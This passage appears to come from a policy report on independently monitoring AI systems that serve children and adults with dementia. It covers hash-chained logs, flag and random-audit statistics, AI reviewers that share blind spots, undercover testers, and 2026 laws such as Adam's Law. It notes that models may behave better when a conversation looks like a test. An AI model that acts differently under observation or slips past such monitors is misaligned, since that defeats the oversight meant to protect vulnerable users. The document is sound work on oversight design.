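A monitor needs records that the provider has not altered. An outside custodian, such as a court or regulator, could prevent later changes with a standard technique:

1. Each day, the provider's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from that day's log and the previous day's hash.
2. The provider sends the hash to the custodian.
3. When an auditor later asks for the log, the auditor recalculates the hashes. If anyone has changed a single word, that day's hash and every later one will fail to match.

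The custodian can't read the conversations, because a hash does not reveal the original text. But matching hashes show only that the log has not changed since the provider hashed it. A provider that never recorded a conversation would still pass this check, and one that deleted its logs would leave the auditor with nothing to read. The custodian should therefore also hold an encrypted copy of each log, with the key kept by someone else. Testers who pose as users can keep copies of their own conversations and check that they appear in the log.

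### False alarms

Nobody could read all the conversations of 100,000 users, so software would have to choose most of the cases for the monitors to read. Suppose that an AI system is harming 0.5% of these users, or 500 people. A program flags 80% of the harmed users and, by mistake, 2% of the others:

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,990 | 2,390 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,510 | 97,610 |
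| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in six is real, because unharmed users outnumber harmed users 199 to 1 and the program wrongly flags 2% of them. This is close to the result of the nursing home claims search, and it is acceptable as long as someone reads the file before anyone acts on the flag. If harm were ten times rarer, the same program would produce 40 real flags and 1,999 false ones, so only about one flag in 51 would be real.

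The table also includes the 100 harmed users whom the program missed. In practice, the provider would see 2,390 flags, find 400 real cases among them, and not know how many cases it had missed.

### Random audits

To find out what the flags miss, monitors need to read some cases chosen at random from all users. If 0.5% of users are harmed, the chance that one random case involves no harm is 0.995, and the chance that *n* cases all involve no harm is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmed user, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

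- 0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 597.7, so 598 cases

The number of cases needed is almost the same for a million users as for 100,000, so random audits are relatively cheap for large providers. But the calculation assumes that the auditor always recognises harm. An auditor who recognises it 60% of the time would need 998 cases.

An audit of this size is much better for estimating how common harm is than for finding the people who need help. On average, 598 cases would include about three of the 500 harmed users. Finding none would be good evidence that the rate is below 0.5%. But if the true rate were 0.1%, which is still 100 people, the audit would probably find none of them.

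Auditors could find more people by giving extra weight to users who have nobody to notice. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 users have no relatives or friends in contact, and that 2% of them are harmed, compared with 0.33% of the rest. The total is still 500. With 600 audits, the average results would be:

| | 10,000 isolated users | 90,000 others | Harmed users found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits in proportion to numbers | 60 audits find 1.2 | 540 audits find 1.8 | 3 |
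| Half the audits in each group | 300 audits find 6 | 300 audits find 1 | 7 |

The second method finds more than twice as many harmed users for the same work. It can still produce a fair estimate for everyone if the auditors scale each group's result up to the group's full size. Six in 300 implies 200 harmed users among the 10,000, and one in 300 implies 300 among the 90,000. If isolated users turn out to be at no greater risk, sampling them more heavily finds no more cases overall, but it still directs more of the auditing to people who have no other protection.

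The provider would have to guess which users are isolated, using signs such as a missing emergency contact or a guardian that is an agency. An abusive carer could hide a user's isolation by signing up as the emergency contact, so users who show none of these signs need random audits too.

If a reviewer spent half an hour on each flagged case and two hours on each of the 598 random ones, the work would take about 2,400 hours a year. Serving 100,000 users would therefore require between one and two full-time reviewers.

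### AI reviewers

Providers will probably want AI to do this reading, and it could cover far more conversations than people can. But an AI reviewer may share the faults of the system it checks. In the example above, a second reviewer with the same 80% success rate would find 80 of the 100 missed users if its errors were independent of the first reviewer's, but none if it made exactly the same errors.

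Srinivasan and colleagues tried several kinds of review in which the reviewers ran on the same model as the coders. None reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to check the safety of the whole system. Shared blind spots could explain this, but the reviewers may also have simply approved whatever piece of work they were given, and the study did not test reviewers built on a different model.

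The same researchers had a Claude model read the agents' transcripts and required it to quote a passage as evidence for each behaviour it recorded. A monitor could follow the same rule, since a person can check a quoted passage quickly. Quotations help prevent false alarms, but they don't reveal harm that the AI missed. Reviewers from different developers would help catch such harm, as would people reading a random sample of the conversations the AI had passed.

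### Comparing the logs with other records

When a personal agent spends a user's money, the agent's log and the bank statement should both show the payment. If only the bank statement shows it, the log may be incomplete. If both show it, the agent made the payment, and an auditor can ask, as Minnesota's auditors do, whether the spending benefited the person. For example, a weekly grocery delivery for a woman who lives in a nursing home would be worth a phone call, because she probably already gets meals there.

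Hospital claims have already exposed injuries that care homes failed to report, and they could also reveal AI faults that affect many users at once. Suppose a provider's older users normally make 50 hospital visits a month for accidental poisoning, and the number rises to 80 in the month after the provider updates its chatbot. Chance alone would usually move the figure by about seven, so a rise of 30 would be a good reason to check the new version's answers about medicines. Investigators would have to compare the figure with that for people who don't use the chatbot, in case something else had changed that month. They wouldn't need to read any conversations until they had found a suspicious rise.

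This requires the provider, hospitals and insurers to share data, and privacy law has blocked simpler data matches. The comparison also would not detect loneliness, humiliation or slow financial pressure.

### Testers who pose as dependent users

Consumer groups found the faults in the Kumma teddy bear by talking to it, and a government could pay for such tests regularly. Testers could play a seven-year-old or a confused widower, using ordinary accounts that the provider can't identify as test accounts. They would need help from clinicians and families, because a person with dementia may repeat a question ten times or agree with whatever the chatbot suggests. Testers who write tidy messages will miss faults that appear only in muddled conversations. A model may also behave better when a conversation looks like a test.

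Testers can also use invented users to check the monitors, as GAO used fake applicants to test the certification of guardians. Suppose testers add 50 invented conversations containing known harm to the logs, and the monitors find 30. The monitors' detection rate is then about 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. Auditors can use this rate to correct the results of random audits. If they find three harmed users in 600 cases, the corrected estimate is five.

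Independent researchers who test AI systems risk losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the terms of service. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that providers accept reports of all kinds of flaws, as many already do for security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. It also proposes a standard form for reports and a way to pass them to other providers whose systems may have the same flaw. These measures would help dependent users, who can't write such reports themselves, but only if researchers take an interest in those users.

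### Visits and protected staff

Some harm will be visible only to someone who meets the user. A woman with dementia may not remember what her assistant told her yesterday, but a visitor can see that she has lost weight or that unopened parcels fill her hallway. The visitor should see her without her carer and with the AI system switched off. If a voice assistant records the conversation and her carer can play it back, she could be as inhibited as she would be with the carer in the room. The monitor could visit users after serious flags, and also visit a small random sample of users.

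A provider's employees may learn of a fault long before any outsider. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects employees who disclose significant health and safety risks, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for the catastrophic risks it covers at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An agent that took $5,000 from each of 10,000 people with dementia would do $50 million of damage, a twentieth of the financial threshold. The law also does not protect outside firms that evaluate models. California's general labour law protects employees who report a suspected breach of any statute, but that is little help if the harm breaks no law. In the EU, a whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

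Employees also need to believe that reporting is worth the risk. In a survey of staff at leading AI companies, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. Respondents may be unusually worried, but the accountant in the Ayudando Guardians case kept quiet for five years, and a provider's staff might do the same if they saw no point in speaking. A channel for reports about dependent users should lead to the monitor, accept anonymous reports, and cover contractors, who do much of the reading of flagged conversations.

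### A deadline to act

Detection is wasted if nobody has to respond to what it finds. In Minnesota, courts never held hearings on some of the auditors' most serious findings, and Robodebt continued for years after officials warned that it was wrong.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. CalMatters reports that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests. They go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the office will publish its own report on the incidents starting in 2027.

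Designers of an AI system for dependent users should name the body that receives each finding and set a deadline for acting on it. The deadline might be one day if someone's life is in danger and 30 days if money is missing. If the body missed the deadline, the case would go automatically to a judge, and the body would have to publish its number of overdue cases. Because deadlines tempt busy officials to close cases without investigating them, an outside auditor should reopen a few closed cases at random.

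### What the law covers in late 2026

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, comes closest to requiring some of this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that requires companion chatbot companies to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. They think the law will cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions.

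The law's text, which CalMatters publishes, shows how far it goes:

- Existing chatbots need their first audit by January 2029 and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.
- The auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether it follows its own policies. The law does not require the auditor to read a sample of children's conversations.
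- The state attorney general receives a summary, and can demand the full report only for cause.
- From July 2027, anyone can report a risk to a child directly to the company. The attorney general must set up a public complaints channel by 2028.
- Once a company has warned a parent about a suicide risk, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

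These audits may be more like reading a conservator's paperwork than checking it against bank statements. An auditor could find that a company has a good policy on chatbots flirting with children without learning how often its chatbot breaks that policy. The company also keeps the conversations itself, and the duty to preserve them does not cover financial harm.

The provisions on parents include an exception for dangerous parents, but they are incomplete. If a company believes a child is about to attempt suicide, it can connect the child to a crisis line or alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless alerting the parent would risk serious harm to the child. After a child seriously self-harms, the company must notify a parent if practicable, and that section does not repeat the exception. The law defines a parent as a parent or legal guardian. Many foster carers are neither,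 so it isn't clear whom the company should notify about a foster child.

Other state laws do less. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require companies to tell users, including adults, that they are talking to an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Washington's law also requires providers to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. A similar rule in New Jersey would have been directly relevant to Wongbandue. In October, New York enacted a ban on a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with under-18s, which takes effect in January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The state attorney general can sue over violations only after someone discovers them.

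More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. One of them, Michigan's SB 760, has passed one chamber and would require age checks and restrict what chatbots say to minors. The tracker lists no independent audit among the bill's requirements.

Under the EU's AI Act, a single death can count as a serious incident. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive reports of serious incidents. The Act classes systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, which would include something like the Arkansas algorithm. But amendments in July 2026 delayed the duties for such systems by 16 months, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Ordinary chatbots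 are mostly outside the high-risk category, though providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents. In either case, the provider can only report harm it knows about.

| Rule | Child | Adult with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | Yes, with audits of company controls by 2029 | Only through complaints, or if the company gives everyone the children's protections |
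| New York's October 2026 law | Yes | No |
| The twelve state laws | AI notices and crisis referrals, with extra protections in ten states | AI notices and crisis referrals |
| SB 53 | Only in extreme incidents | Only in extreme incidents |
| EU incident reports | If the duty covers the system or model and the provider knows of the harm | The same |

These rules do very little for adults with dementia. Lawmakers can define a child by age, and phones and app stores can pass that age to a chatbot company. Dementia has no equivalent signal, and a law that made companies guess which users were losing their memory would create other problems.

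### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and a user who expects a stranger to read the conversation may stop asking for help. Losing that help is a serious harm, especially for a teenager who is being abused at home.

The design can limit how much of users' conversations people read. In the example of 100,000 users, human reviewers would open the files of about 3% of users, counting both flags and random audits. A reviewer could start with the flagged passage, without the user's name, and ask for more only if the passage was worrying. Monitors should not routinely pass conversations to parents or carers. Adam's Law at least requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified.

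Adults could also name a monitor in advance, much as a broker's customer names a trusted contact. Someone newly diagnosed with dementia could do this while still able to decide. An adult who doesn't want any human to read their conversations should usually be able to refuse. But if carers could refuse on the person's behalf, abusive carers would be the most likely to do it, so the monitor should hear the refusal from the user in private.

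Even without independent review, many dependent users have limited privacy in their conversations with an AI system. The provider already stores the conversations, and a guardian or parent who holds the phone can read them. An independent outsider who might help often has the least access.

### Who pays the monitor

Under Adam's Law, each company arranges its own audit. Corporate auditors, who work under a similar arrangement, often lose a client after exposing its fraud, and an AI auditor who wants more work has the same reason to be lenient.

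California has tried to address this with a second law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. A June 2026 version of the bill, published by CalMatters, barred auditors from relationships likely to impair their objectivity and from retaliating against employees for whistleblowing. The state could remove auditors who broke the rules. A third law, SB 813, sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems, but *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary, and companies with problems to hide have especially little reason to take part.

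It would be safer if all providers paid into a common fund and a public body chose each company's auditor. The auditor would then lose nothing by reporting bad news. The public body could still become too friendly with the industry, as regulators sometimes do. Publishing the results of tests with invented users would make that easier to notice, because a monitor that missed most of the planted cases would have to explain why.

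Companies can also influence which products a monitor may examine. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. According to Eichen and Leong, Adam's Law keeps an older exemption for stand-alone voice assistants. Because these devices answer when spoken to, they may be the easiest kind of AI for a young child or someone with advanced dementia to use, but the law's auditors will have no duty to check them.
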